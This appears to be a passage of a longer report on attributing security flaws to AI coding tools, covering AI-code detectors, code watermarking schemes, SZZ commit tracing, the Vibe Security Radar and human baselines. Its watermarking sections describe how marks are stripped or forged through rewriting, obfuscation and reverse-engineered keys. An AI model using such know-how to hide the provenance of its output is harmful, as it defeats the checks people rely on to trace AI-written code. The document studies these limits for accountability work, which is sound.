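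The researchers also subtracted the share of fixes labelled AI from the share of vulnerabilities labelled AI. The difference was positive in every language, from 0.4 percentage points for Rust to 7.6 for C#, which they interpreted as a sign that AI introduces more flaws than it repairs. Subtracting would cancel out false alarms if the detector raised them equally often on flawed and repaired code. But the paper's timeline is hard to reconcile with this conclusion, because it shows AI accounting for a larger share of fixes than of vulnerabilities throughout 2022 and for most of 2023.

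The AI share was much higher for some types of flaw, reaching 50.7% for a category the researchers describe as wrongly escaped output and 43.1% for one they describe as weak cryptography. The correction leaves the first figure at about 51% and lowers the second to 33%, so false alarms at the test-set rate can't account for either. AI may be prone to these mistakes. However, these were the two highest shares among many categories, and the detector may be more likely to flag code that escapes output or uses cryptography, whoever wrote it.

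The vulnerabilities labelled AI were about as severe as the others. On a ten-point scale, the median was 7.00 for AI and 7.10 for people, and the difference between the two distributions was not statistically significant (p = 0.091). Mislabelling may have hidden some difference here too, but probably not a large one. If AI had written 30% of the code and the detector's errors were unrelated to severity, those errors would have shrunk any gap in average severity to about 38% of its true size. The observed averages were 6.77 and 6.69, so the true gap would be about 0.2 points.

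Among the vulnerabilities labelled AI, 86.8% were exploitable over a network, compared with 80.8% of those labelled human. Wang and colleagues conclude that flaws in AI code are more exposed to remote attack. But their detector flagged 45% of C# files as AI-written and only 27% of C files, and developers often use C# for web applications and C for low-level software. If the detector labelled the vulnerable code in a similar pattern, the AI group would contain more web code, which attackers can usually reach over a network whether a person or a model wrote it. Comparing flaws within one language and one type of application would help separate the two explanations.

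## Can generated code carry a watermark?

Generated code can carry a watermark, a statistical signal that a provider adds during generation so that somebody can recognise the output later. Because the provider designs this signal, unlike the unintended patterns that detectors rely on, it can estimate in advance how often other writing would match by chance. Code has less room for a watermark than prose does, and rewriting can remove most of the signal.

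### How the standard scheme works

The best-known scheme comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023). At each step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random. The watermark changes this step:

1. A program combines a secret key with the preceding token or tokens to seed a random number generator.
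2. The generator puts a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ, on a "green" list and the rest on a "red" list.
3. The program adds a bonus, δ, to the scores of the green tokens, and the model then picks as usual.

The lists change with the preceding tokens, so no word is green everywhere. Someone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. Without a watermark, the count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, as *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) explains. For a passage of T tokens, the checker calculates:

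z = (count − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens above the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation. The checker flags the passage as watermarked if z exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 4.

Suppose that half the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.5) and the bonus leads the model to pick green tokens 60% of the time:

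| | Short passage | Long passage |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (T) | 40 | 400 |
| Green tokens expected by chance | 20 | 200 |
| Green tokens counted | 24 | 240 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 10 |
| z | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Chance of such a count without a watermark | about 1 in 8 | about 1 in 30,000 |

The short passage provides very little evidence of a watermark, even though it has the same share of green tokens as the longer one. The number of green tokens beyond what is expected by chance grows in proportion to length, but chance variation grows only with the square root of length.

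Converting z to a probability with the usual bell curve would give about 1 in 10 for the short passage, which is too low. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) also reports that the z-test raised more false alarms in tests than theory predicted. An investigator should therefore ask for a false-alarm rate measured on human-written code.

A larger bonus makes short passages easier to recognise. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues also had the program compare several continuations before choosing one, the average z-score passed 5 in as few as 35 tokens. But a stronger watermark can distort the text, and even a small distortion can matter in code.

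### Why a program has little room for a signal

The grammar and conventions that make AI code hard to recognise also leave little room for a watermark. Where they dictate the next token, the model gives that token nearly all the probability, so a watermark that adds a small bonus to other tokens' scores doesn't change the choice. A large bonus might make the model pick a different token, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *RoCoMark* that changing even one token can stop a program from compiling or change what it does.

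The shop's forty lines might contain about 400 tokens. If four in five are forced, about 160 of those 320 tokens will be green by chance. Of the 80 free choices, 48 will be green with the bonus. The total is 208, which gives a z of 0.8, compared with 4.0 for prose of the same length. The checker would need about 10,000 tokens of similar code to reach a z of 4.

*Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) introduced SWEET, which marks only the free choices. It measures the entropy of each step, or how evenly the model spreads its probability across tokens, and applies the bonus only when entropy is above a threshold. The checker then counts only the tokens above that threshold. In the example, it would find 48 green tokens out of 80, which raises z to 1.8 and cuts the length needed from 10,000 tokens to 2,000, but forty lines would still be too few. The checker also takes the original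 prompt as an input, since the entropy of each step depends on it, and an investigator may not have it.

*SWaRL* (2026) found that watermarks from SWEET and the original scheme were easy to detect on most of its benchmarks, but both schemes significantly reduced the share of programs that worked. Its own method uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to write watermarked code that still works, and it struck a better balance between detectability and correctness.

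Other methods use the programming language's grammar. *CodeIP* (2024) avoids favouring tokens that would be invalid at that point in the program. Its watermark also encodes a message, rather than only showing whether the code is watermarked. In one example, the message is 718084, the character codes for "GPT". The checker recovered 95% of the message on average. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method has to predict the type of the next token, and that wrong predictions could make the message easier to damage by editing the code.

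Two methods from 2026 develop this approach. *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* uses grammar to decide where and how strongly to mark the code, and reports a better trade-off between code quality and detection than earlier methods. *SynMark* reports better message recovery, more working programs and greater resistance to editing on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. Files in production systems are much longer, which gives a checker more tokens, but they also mix the work of many people and tools.

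### Marks in names and equivalent constructs

A provider can also watermark code after the model has finished it, by choosing between equivalent ways of writing it. A variable could be called "postcode" or "postal_code", and most loops can be written in two ways. Each choice between two options can carry one bit of a message, so these two choices could distinguish four sources.

*PromptMark* (2026) asks the model itself to make such choices. Its checker reads the first letters of names and comments. The method preserved correct behaviour in around 90% of cases, which is too low for a company that would have to find and repair the other 10%.

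Methods that change finished code under strict rules do much better. *MATRIX* (2026) reports an average detection accuracy of 99.2% with almost no broken programs. In *RoCoMark*, a neural network picks a variable name and a syntax change from lists of valid options, and more than 99.7% of the marked programs passed their tests. Researchers have largely solved the problem of marking code without breaking it, at least for short programs.

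### What survives editing

Ordinary editing affects the two kinds of mark differently. A formatter that moves line breaks removes part of a token-level signal, because it changes some of the preceding tokens that determine the green lists. It doesn't change names, so a mark in the names survives. Renaming variables damages both kinds, but a mark that also uses syntax can partly survive.

Refactoring, or restructuring code without changing what it does, is a harder test. Researchers usually report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked sample scores higher than an unmarked one. A perfect checker scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. *Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.73 for a watermark called RoSeMary after an AI model, instructed to remove the watermark, refactored the code.

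Zhang and colleagues trained their watermark to survive rewriting. Over several rounds, a language model rewrote marked code in increasingly disruptive ways, and they retrained the marking system on the results. Against rewriting by five language models, including GPT-5.5, the system achieved an average AUROC of 0.742. The checker recovered 75.3% of the message's bits, where guessing would recover 50%. If bit errors were independent, an eight-bit message would survive intact only about one time in ten, although error-correcting codes can help.

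An AUROC of 0.742 is too low to justify accusing anyone. If the scores of marked and unmarked code followed bell curves of equal width, a checker that flagged 1% of unmarked code would catch only about 8% of the rewritten code. These tests treat rewriting as an attack, but developers now often ask one model to tidy up code that another model wrote, which could damage a watermark unintentionally.

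Obfuscation, which makes a program hard to read while preserving its behaviour, damages watermarks the most. Some companies routinely obfuscate their software to protect it from copying. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) tested marks that depend on short runs of tokens, as the green-list scheme does, and found that obfuscation reduced AUROC to about 0.5, which is no better than chance. The paper also proves that, under an assumption its experiments support, a checker would eventually flag marked code no more often than unmarked code.

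Copying only part of the output or mixing it with unmarked code also weakens the signal. Copying 100 of the 400 tokens in the earlier prose example lowers z from 4 to 2. Putting all 400 in a file with 1,200 unmarked tokens also lowers z to 2, because the excess stays at 40 while chance variation doubles. Checking each part of the file separately avoids this dilution, but each extra check increases the risk of a false alarm.

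### Who holds the key?

If the key is secret, only the provider or someone it trusts can check for the mark. Investigators who suspect a provider's model after an incident would therefore depend on that provider for evidence. Publishing the key would let anyone check, but it would also help people remove the mark or forge it. Someone could then make faulty human-written code appear to come from a particular company's model.

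Keeping the key secret doesn't fully prevent this. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) notes that attackers can reverse-engineer some schemes and then remove or imitate the mark. As a compromise, RoSeMary uses zero-knowledge verification, a cryptographic method that lets the owner prove the mark is present without revealing the secret behind it.

Outsiders without the key struggle to establish even that a model is watermarked. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) asked Claude models to complete sentences with one of four words. A keyed watermark should make the preferred word change with the digits just before it. A published test based on this idea found no watermark in ten set-ups on Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic had stated that the model was watermarked.

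A redesigned test found a shift of 0.57 on Fable, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 on two Claude models without watermarks. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and some digits more than others, so the result was inconclusive under rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand. By November, Anthropic listed both comparison models as watermarked. One of them, Sonnet 5, then showed a shift of 0.47, up from 0.12, in a pattern much like Fable's. That change is good evidence that the test was detecting the watermark, but the other model, Haiku 4.5, hardly changed, and an open model with no watermark produced a shift of 0.59 in a similar test.

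### Which coding models are watermarked in late 2026?

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes Claude's watermark as a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. The method draws many candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and uses secret keys to pick the winner in a knockout tournament, rather than adding a bonus to some tokens. When only one token makes sense, nearly all the candidates are the same, so the tournament leaves almost no signal. Accordingly, Anthropic reports that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text, with more room for it in arbitrary choices such as the wording of comments.

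Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the watermark covers text from supported models worldwide, including in Claude Code. Supported models include Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Text from some older models, such as Opus 4.6, may not carry the mark reliably if a customer changes certain settings that control how the model picks tokens.

Google's position is less well documented. In the forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a reply on Google's behalf first denied that text from the Gemini API was watermarked. A correction then confirmed that it was, along with text from Google AI Studio and the coding tool Antigravity. The thread doesn't establish whether source code carries a usable signal.

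OpenAI calls its watermarking system textGrain. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that it applies to eligible output in the European Union and that API customers elsewhere can opt in. *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026) says the system also covers code, but OpenAI's own announcement, *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, describes it as a text watermark. Codex writes explanations of its changes as well as code, so a watermark on Codex output does not necessarily cover the code.

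| Provider | Watermarked output | Does it include source code? | Who can check text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Text from supported Claude models, worldwide | Yes, with a weaker signal | Approved organisations, in a private preview |
| Google | Text from the Gemini API, AI Studio and Antigravity | Unclear | No public tool |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex output in the EU; optional for API customers | Reported, but unclear | Researchers first |

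Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a large gap in watermarking. The person running the model controls the step that picks each token and can leave the watermark out. Researchers have trained models to produce a mark without a separate step, but anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove the mark.

A key also detects only one provider's mark. If a check with Anthropic's key finds nothing, the code could still have come from Codex in the United States, an open-weight model, an older version of Claude or a person. To cover the whole market, an investigator would need access to every provider's checker, and would still miss code from models that don't watermark it.

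### Does EU law require marks in source code?

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains.

Guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published in July exclude source code from this duty, along with configuration files and comments that form an integral part of the code. The Commission reasons that the duty exists to protect people from deception, while code is meant for computers to run. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and a court could read the law differently.

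William Fry, another law firm, thinks the exclusion probably doesn't extend to separate documentation or explanations. If the shop's assistant wrote forty lines of code and a page describing them, the provider might have to mark the page but not the code. Anthropic seems to mark code because it applies the watermark to everything a model writes, not because the guidelines require it.

The guidelines also exclude actions that people aren't meant to perceive directly, such as an agent's web requests. By the same reasoning, a command like the one that reportedly deleted the AWS environment would probably need no mark. Providers must give people exposed to marked content a way to check it, but they don't have to keep a full history of the content's origin and changes.

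### What would a watermark establish about an incident?

If a check found Claude's watermark in the shop's payment page, that would be good evidence that Claude had processed part of the page. Anthropic cautions that the mark doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, so the developer might have written the faulty rule and asked Claude to tidy it up. The mark also doesn't identify the user or the conversation.

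The watermark check also could not show that Claude wrote the faulty line, because the signal builds up over many tokens, and in Claude's code much of it may come from the comments. Even a perfect record that Claude wrote the line would establish only where the line came from. It would not establish whether or how the line caused the incident, or whether the incident would have happened without Claude.

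The strength of the evidence depends on the checker's error rates. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's checker caught about 80% of 200-token passages when set to flag 1% of unmarked ones. After somebody had changed a quarter of the words, it caught only 17%. If 30% of a company's code came from a marked model, and the checker did equally well on code, its results would change the odds like this:

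| | Chance the model was involved if the checker finds a mark | Chance if it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited output | 97% | 8% |
| A quarter of the words changed | 88% | 26% |

A positive result would remain useful after editing, but the investigator would learn almost nothing from a negative one. Code would probably give worse results than these, because it leaves fewer free choices in how it is written. Tools that don't add a watermark weaken a negative result further. If half of the company's AI code came from such tools, finding no mark would lower the chance of AI involvement only from 30% to about 20%, even with no editing.

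Watermarks could not have helped attribute the Moonwell incident, because the faulty change dates from February 2026, six months before Anthropic announced its scheme. They also would not have helped with the Amazon shop incident that involved an AI tool's bad advice, because any watermark would have been in the advice, not in the change the engineer made.

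## How is a flaw traced to the change that introduced it?

A watermark or detector can at most suggest that a model wrote part of a file. To learn whether the model wrote the flaw, an investigator has to find the bug-introducing change, the commit that first put the flaw into the code. Software researchers have a standard method for finding that commit, and a team at Georgia Tech has combined it with a search for AI signatures to count vulnerabilities that AI tools introduced.

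### The SZZ method

The method takes its name from Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. Suppose that the online shop prints delivery labels with these five lines of Python:

```
1  def label(address):
2      name = address["name"]
3      postcode = address["postcode"].upper()
4      country = address["country"]
5      return name + ", " + postcode + ", " + country
```

Line 3 crashes if an address has no postcode. A developer repairs it by changing line 3 so that a missing postcode counts as blank. SZZ works backwards from that repair:

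1. Find the fixing commit, for instance by searching for commit messages that mention the bug report.
2. List the lines that the fix changed or deleted. Here that is only line 3.
3. Ask the version history which commit last touched those lines before the fix. Git's command for this is called "git blame".

The history of the five lines might look like this:

| Lines | Last changed in | Purpose of that commit |
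|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Commit A | Print the customer's name |
| 3 | Commit B | Add the postcode |
| 4–5 | Commit C | Add the country, so that the shop can post orders abroad |

SZZ therefore identifies commit B. If B's message has a trailer naming Claude, that is evidence that an AI tool contributed to the change containing the faulty line.

### Where the line history misleads

If a formatter run after commit B changed the spacing on line 3, git blame would show the formatting commit. Moving the function to another file can have the same effect. A fix may also clean up lines unrelated to the bug, and SZZ would then attribute the bug to whoever wrote those lines.

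Researchers have spent twenty years trying to filter out such errors, with little success. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, tested the original method on Linux kernel fixes whose developers had recorded which commit introduced the bug. Its F1 score was 0.54. Six refined versions, which ignore formatting or refactoring changes, or choose among the candidates by a simple rule, all scored lower, from 0.44 to 0.52.

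Missing checks are harder still to trace. The shop's developer could have left line 3 alone and added a line above it that tests for a postcode. That fix changes no existing line, so SZZ has nothing to look up. *AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 17.47% of the fixes in a Linux dataset only add lines. In another 7.20%, the bug came from a different file. For example, a developer renames a function and forgets to update a call to it in another file. The fix changes the call, but the call's history doesn't lead to the renaming.

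Sometimes two changes create a flaw together. Line 3 worked while the shop posted orders only within a country where every address has a postcode. It began to crash when commit C allowed foreign addresses. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) reports four real cases like this among 79 Java fixes. In each, a test passed before the later commit, failed after it, and passed again after the fix.

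Both commits pass the but-for test, so which one "introduced" the flaw depends on the definition. Lyu and colleagues instruct their system to name the commit that contains the faulty logic and to ignore one that merely triggers it. In Kondo and colleagues' data, developers labeled the triggering commit instead in some cases. If an assistant wrote line 3 and a person wrote commit C, the crash is attributed to AI under the first definition and to the person under the second.

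### Language models as investigators

Language models brought the first large improvement. Risse and Böhme's Simple-SZZ-Agent gives a model the fix, its commit message and the history of every file the fix changed. The model picks out short strings, typically about 21 characters long, and searches the older commits for them. One Linux fix added a missing check for a function's use, a kind of fix that the original SZZ can't trace. The model searched for the function's name and found the commit that had introduced it.

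Lyu and colleagues let a model explore the repository with five search tools, including git blame. The table compares F1 scores on four datasets:

| Method | Linux | GitHub, C and C++ | GitHub, Java | Apache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| AgentSZZ | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The first two rows come from Risse and Böhme and the third from Lyu and colleagues. The two studies used different samples and averaged the scores differently, so small gaps between the two agents mean little. Simple-SZZ-Agent scored 0.82 on Linux fixes published after its model's training data ended, so the models had not simply memorised the answers.

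Apache bugs are introduced by an average of 1.46 commits each, compared with 1.04 for Linux, but Lyu and colleagues' agent tends to name only one. This suggests that flaws introduced by several commits remain a problem even for the better methods.

Kondo and colleagues got a score of 0.771 by giving Claude Code a repository and a fix with almost no instructions. They then examined the 22 cases where its answer differed from the official label. Claude Code was wrong in six, the official label was wrong in seven, and nine were ambiguous or incomplete. After they corrected four labels and dropped 12 cases, the score rose to 0.938. This figure is probably too high, because they checked only the labels that Claude Code disagreed with and would have missed wrong labels that matched its answers. An investigator also can't drop a real incident because its cause is ambiguous.

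When AI-signed commits are rare, even a good tracer can wrongly attribute many flaws to AI. Suppose that ten of 1,000 flaws come from signed commits and the tracer is right 80% of the time. It correctly traces eight of the ten, but it also traces 198 of the other 990 to the wrong commit. If 2% of those wrong commits have an AI signature, the tracer adds about four false cases, so a third of the flaws it attributes to AI are mistakes. Anyone who uses tracing to count AI's flaws therefore needs a second check on each match.

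### The Vibe Security Radar, tier by tier

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* applies SZZ to security advisories, which are public notices of vulnerabilities. Many of them correspond to CVEs. The project began in May 2025, and its pipeline has six tiers:

1. **Advisories.** The program loads notices in bulk from two collections, OSV and the GitHub Advisory Database. It includes GitHub entries that nobody there has reviewed.
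2. **Fixing commits.** It reads the references in the US National Vulnerability Database for links to the commit or pull request that repaired each flaw.
3. **Fallback search.** If it still has no fix, it searches GitHub for commits that mention the advisory's identifier.
4. **Line history.** It runs an SZZ-style git blame on the files that matter for security. When it meets a squash-merge, it asks GitHub for the original commits.
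5. **AI signatures.** It checks each suspected commit for the trailers, bot addresses and message markers of 40 AI coding tools. It ignores ordinary automation, such as Dependabot, which updates a project's components.
6. **Causality check.** A language model reads the fix to work out what the flaw was and which files matter, a result that tier 4 also uses. It then judges whether each signed commit introduced the flaw, and the program discards a case if the answer for every signed commit is "unrelated" or "unlikely".

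The last tier deals with the false matches that tracing alone would produce, but its accuracy is uncertain. The Vibe Security Radar's methodology page lists Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a lightweight model, as the judge, while recent entries on the front page credit GPT-5.4. Georgia Tech SSLab describes the process in the notes to its published code: a first screening has about 80% precision, and an agent then investigates more closely, using its tools up to 50 times. The lab gives no error rate for the final verdicts there, yet it calls the resulting count a "strict lower bound", which would be true only if the verdicts included no false cases.

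The final check can also only remove cases. If git blame wrongly traces an AI tool's flaw to a person's unsigned commit, tier 5 drops the case without a model checking it.

The program probably fails to trace some flaws that consist of a missing check. In Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, the project's founder, Hanqing Zhao, gives the example of an agent that builds something without authentication. The fix for such a flaw may consist entirely of new lines, which git blame can't trace to an earlier change. Unless the program has another way to handle these fixes, it will tend to miss the kind of flaw that Zhao regards as typical of agents.

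Even a signature on the right commit doesn't show who wrote the vulnerable line. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which looks for traces of AI in commits that repair vulnerabilities, calls its matches "candidate" cases and does not claim that a machine verifiably wrote the code. The radar is advertised on its front page as showing "real CVEs where AI-generated code introduced the vulnerability", but a trailer alone can't support that claim.

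### What do the radar's counts measure?

The radar found about 18 cases in 2025. In 2026 it found six in January, 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* dates the total of 74 to 20 March, so the 35 cases don't cover the whole month. By 24 March the total was 78, from 46,831 advisories, of which 24% had a known fix. The website still showed those figures in June.

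The program could trace a flaw only if its advisory had a fix. About 11,240 of the 46,831 advisories (24%) had one, and 78 is about 0.7% of those, compared with 0.17% of all advisories. As a share of traceable flaws, 78 is slightly higher still, because some of the fixes only add lines and so can't be traced.

This 0.7% is the share of flaws that came with an AI signature, not the share of AI-written changes that turned out to be flawed. Calculating the second share would require the total number of AI-written changes. If signed AI commits made up 0.7% of the code in which people found these flaws, the figure would suggest that AI code was about as risky as the rest. If they made up 0.1%, it would suggest that AI code was about seven times as risky.

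The figure also depends on which tools leave identifiable traces. Of the 35 cases in March, 27 involved Claude Code and four involved GitHub Copilot. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code "always leaves a signature", while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. The counts therefore can't show which tool is safer.

The radar needs public code and a public fix, so it misses all closed-source software and could not have found a fault in the shop's private repository or in Amazon's. Advisories can also describe flaws that do not exist. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that AI invented 54 of 55 CVEs attributed to one repository, and that they still reached the US government's database. An invented flaw has no genuine fix, so it would inflate the total of 46,831 more than the number with a known fix.

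Zhao warned that the low count doesn't mean AI code is safe. He told The Register that Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits, so AI code would have to be implausibly safe to account for only 74 of some 50,000 vulnerabilities. He concluded that the low number reflects "detection blind spots". He is right that the count doesn't show that AI code is safe, but blind spots are probably not the main reason for the gap between the 4% share of commits and AI's share of vulnerabilities. The 4% presumably also counts only signed commits, so unsigned code is missing from both figures. Counting only advisories with a known fix shrinks the gap from about 27-fold to about sixfold. The rest could easily come from the mix of projects, since few people look for vulnerabilities in small personal projects, and from the time it takes to find a flaw.

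### The delay between writing a flaw and finding it

The 4% covers commits made in early 2026, but many of the advisories describe flaws in much older code. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) cites a 2017 study by Li and Paxson, which calculated the median lifespan of security bugs in each project and found that the median of those medians was 438 days. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) put the typical wait before disclosure at 218 weeks, but noted that its method probably overstates the delay because advisories often list every version up to a certain one as affected.

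A flaw written on 1 January 2026 would surface in March 2027 after the first delay and in March 2030 after the second. If flaws surfaced at a steady rate with a median of 438 days, people would find only about 13% of them within 90 days. The radar's March figures would therefore have left out most of the vulnerabilities that AI tools wrote in early 2026, however good its detection was. Both delays also describe only flaws that somebody eventually found.

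Past delays in finding flaws may be a poor guide to 2026, because AI now helps people search for them. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that monthly CVE disclosures doubled during the year. The research group Epoch AI counted around 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations in June and around 2,500 in July. The July figure is about five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery. Faster searching would reveal old flaws introduced by humans and new ones introduced by AI at the same time, so AI's share of the flaws found could rise or fall.

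Developers were committing more signed AI code, and flaws in earlier AI code were starting to surface, so the rise from six cases in January to 35 in March doesn't show that AI code became more dangerous.

The monthly total can also jump when researchers focus on a single project. OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, accounted for about 20 of the 74 cases and for five of the ten most recent cases on the radar's front page in late March.

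### Is the true number five to ten times higher?

Zhao estimates that the real number of AI-introduced vulnerabilities is five to ten times what the radar detects, or roughly 400 to 700 across open-source software. Zhao bases this mainly on OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories and appears to rely heavily on vibe coding. The team could confirm only about 20 cases there because, Zhao says, the project's developers had stripped most of the AI traces.

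If AI had introduced all 300 flaws, the radar would have missed 14 out of every 15 in this project. That seems to support a multiplier of 15, so five to ten may look cautious. But the estimate is for all open-source software, and OpenClaw's share can be separated from the rest:

| | Confirmed by the radar | Needed for a total of 400 | Needed for a total of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, if AI introduced every flaw | 20 | 300 | 300 |
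| All other projects | 54 | 100 | 400 |
| Multiplier for other projects | – | about 2 | about 7 |

The lower end of the range therefore requires little undercounting outside OpenClaw. The upper end assumes that other projects hide AI's work about half as thoroughly as OpenClaw does, but one unusual project is weak evidence for that. Securelist's *Vulnerability reports* ranked OpenClaw 12th by number of vulnerabilities published in the second quarter of 2026, with more than 200 CVEs. Few open-source projects attract so much scrutiny, and an author who strips out trailers may not be typical either.

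The assumption that AI introduced every OpenClaw flaw is also doubtful. People who rely heavily on AI still write some code and make some design decisions. The radar may also have missed some of the 280 other flaws for reasons unrelated to stripped traces, such as a missing link to the fix. If only 24% of OpenClaw's advisories had a known fix, the same share as in the whole database, the radar could have traced only 72 of them. Finding signatures on 20 of 72 would imply a multiplier of 3.6 for missing signatures, not 15.

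But the missing fixes are a reason to think the total is too low. If AI-signed flaws were equally common among the advisories without a fix, the 78 cases would become 325, more than four times as many, even without counting unsigned code. Some of those advisories, though, concern closed-source software, which Zhao's estimate leaves out. A multiplier of five to ten is therefore plausible, but the OpenClaw figures don't establish it.

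The most direct check would be to draw a random sample of the OpenClaw advisories that the radar missed, trace each flaw by hand, and ask the maintainers for their records of who wrote the code. The team could also measure the radar's recall by running it on projects that keep line-level records of AI authorship and calculating the share of known AI flaws it catches, though these projects may also be more likely to keep their trailers.

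*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) works in the opposite direction from the radar. It starts with signed commits from five AI assistants in more than 6,000 repositories, runs automated code checkers before and after each commit, and follows each new problem to the project's latest version. It doesn't need an advisory or a fix, so it could show how many flaws in signed code the radar misses for lack of one. It can't measure how much AI code is unsigned, and a checker's warning is often not a vulnerability an attacker could use.

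The Georgia Tech team plans to recognise AI code from its style, without metadata, which could make the count less accurate. About 11,160 advisories had a known fix but no confirmed AI link. If a detector wrongly flagged only 1% of the code behind them, it would add about 110 false cases, more than the radar's current total.

### The tracer removes a commit, not the AI

When the radar works, it provides evidence about provenance (an AI tool contributed to this commit) and mechanism (this commit introduced the flaw). It doesn't try to establish the counterfactual (whether the flaw would have appeared without the tool) or record whether an attacker ever used the flaw.

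When Lyu and colleagues' system has several suspect commits, it applies a but-for test of whether the bug would exist if a given commit had not been introduced. This test doesn't establish what would have happened without the assistant. The shop wanted postcodes on its labels, so without the assistant somebody would probably have written line 3 by hand, perhaps with the same mistake.

One of the OpenClaw entries is a real example of the same gap. The code put an identifier from outside the program into a file path without validating it, which could let an attacker write files where they shouldn't be. Programmers made this mistake long before AI assistants existed. The radar's evidence that Claude Code contributed to the commit doesn't show whether a developer working without it would have validated the identifier.

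## Which human baseline is the right comparison?

Without Claude Code, a careful security engineer probably would have validated that identifier, but a hurried beginner might not have. The choice of human baseline can therefore determine whether AI looks safer or more dangerous than people, even when everyone agrees on how often AI-assisted work fails.

### How the choice changes the answer

Suppose that the online shop's developer uses an AI assistant, and that 3% of the resulting changes contain a fault that would crash a page. The table compares that rate with five baselines, using invented figures:

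| Baseline | Failures with the assistant | Failures in the baseline | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same developer without AI | 3% | 4% | 0.75 |
| An average developer | 3% | 2% | 1.5 |
| A careful expert | 3% | 1% | 3 |
| The task left undone | 3% | 0% | None; every failure is extra |
| The whole team without AI, counting only faults that get past review | 2% | 1% | 2 |

In this example, the developer's code has fewer faults before review when the assistant helps, yet the team's customers see twice as many crashes. Reviewers catch three in four faults when the developer works alone but only one in three when the assistant helps, perhaps because they have more code to read or because the code looks tidier.

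The average-developer baseline confuses the assistant's effect with the developer's skill. The shop's developer is worse than average without AI, so the ratio of 1.5 reflects the developer's lack of skill rather than a bad assistant. No code can beat a baseline of leaving the task undone, because unwritten code can't crash, or a baseline of perfection. After a favourable study of driverless cars, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association complained in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect such cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record.

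As with the Lipitor doses, the right baseline depends on the question. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) gives the example of drug trials, which compare a new drug with a placebo to learn whether it works and with an existing drug to learn whether it works better. To judge whether AI is making a shop's website less reliable, the most useful baseline is usually the same team doing the same work under its usual review without the assistant, because that is the process the assistant changed. The expert baseline is suited to judging whether the shop took enough care.

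### Failure rates and failure totals

Even with a sensible baseline, the failure rate and the number of failures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month by hand and 2% of them fail, which gives two failures a month. With an assistant, it makes 180 changes a month and 1.5% fail, which gives an average of 2.7 failures a month, even though each change is less likely to fail.

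At these rates, the total rises once the team makes more than 133 changes a month. To keep it from rising, each AI-assisted change would have to replace at least three quarters of a hand-made one (1.5 divided by 2). Here, 180 AI-assisted changes replaced 100 hand-made ones, so each replaced only 0.56 of one.

The rate is more useful to a developer deciding how to make a necessary change, while the total matters more to customers and to the staff who repair the site at night. Neither figure shows whether the 80 extra changes were worth the additional failures.

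Some software would not exist without AI. Suppose that the volunteers who run a village hall use an AI tool to build a booking site, and the site leaks people's phone numbers. Without AI they would have kept a paper diary, so the fair comparison is with the diary, not with software written by professional programmers. The leak would not have happened without AI, but somebody could have lost the diary and exposed the same numbers, which a count of software failures would not include.

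A full total would also subtract the failures that AI prevents. If the team uses AI to search its old code for flaws, and the repairs prevent one failure a month, the total falls from 2.7 to 1.7, which is lower than before the team used AI. But prevented failures are hard to count. Many flaws never harm anyone, so repairing ten of them might prevent ten failures or none, and a repair can introduce a new flaw.

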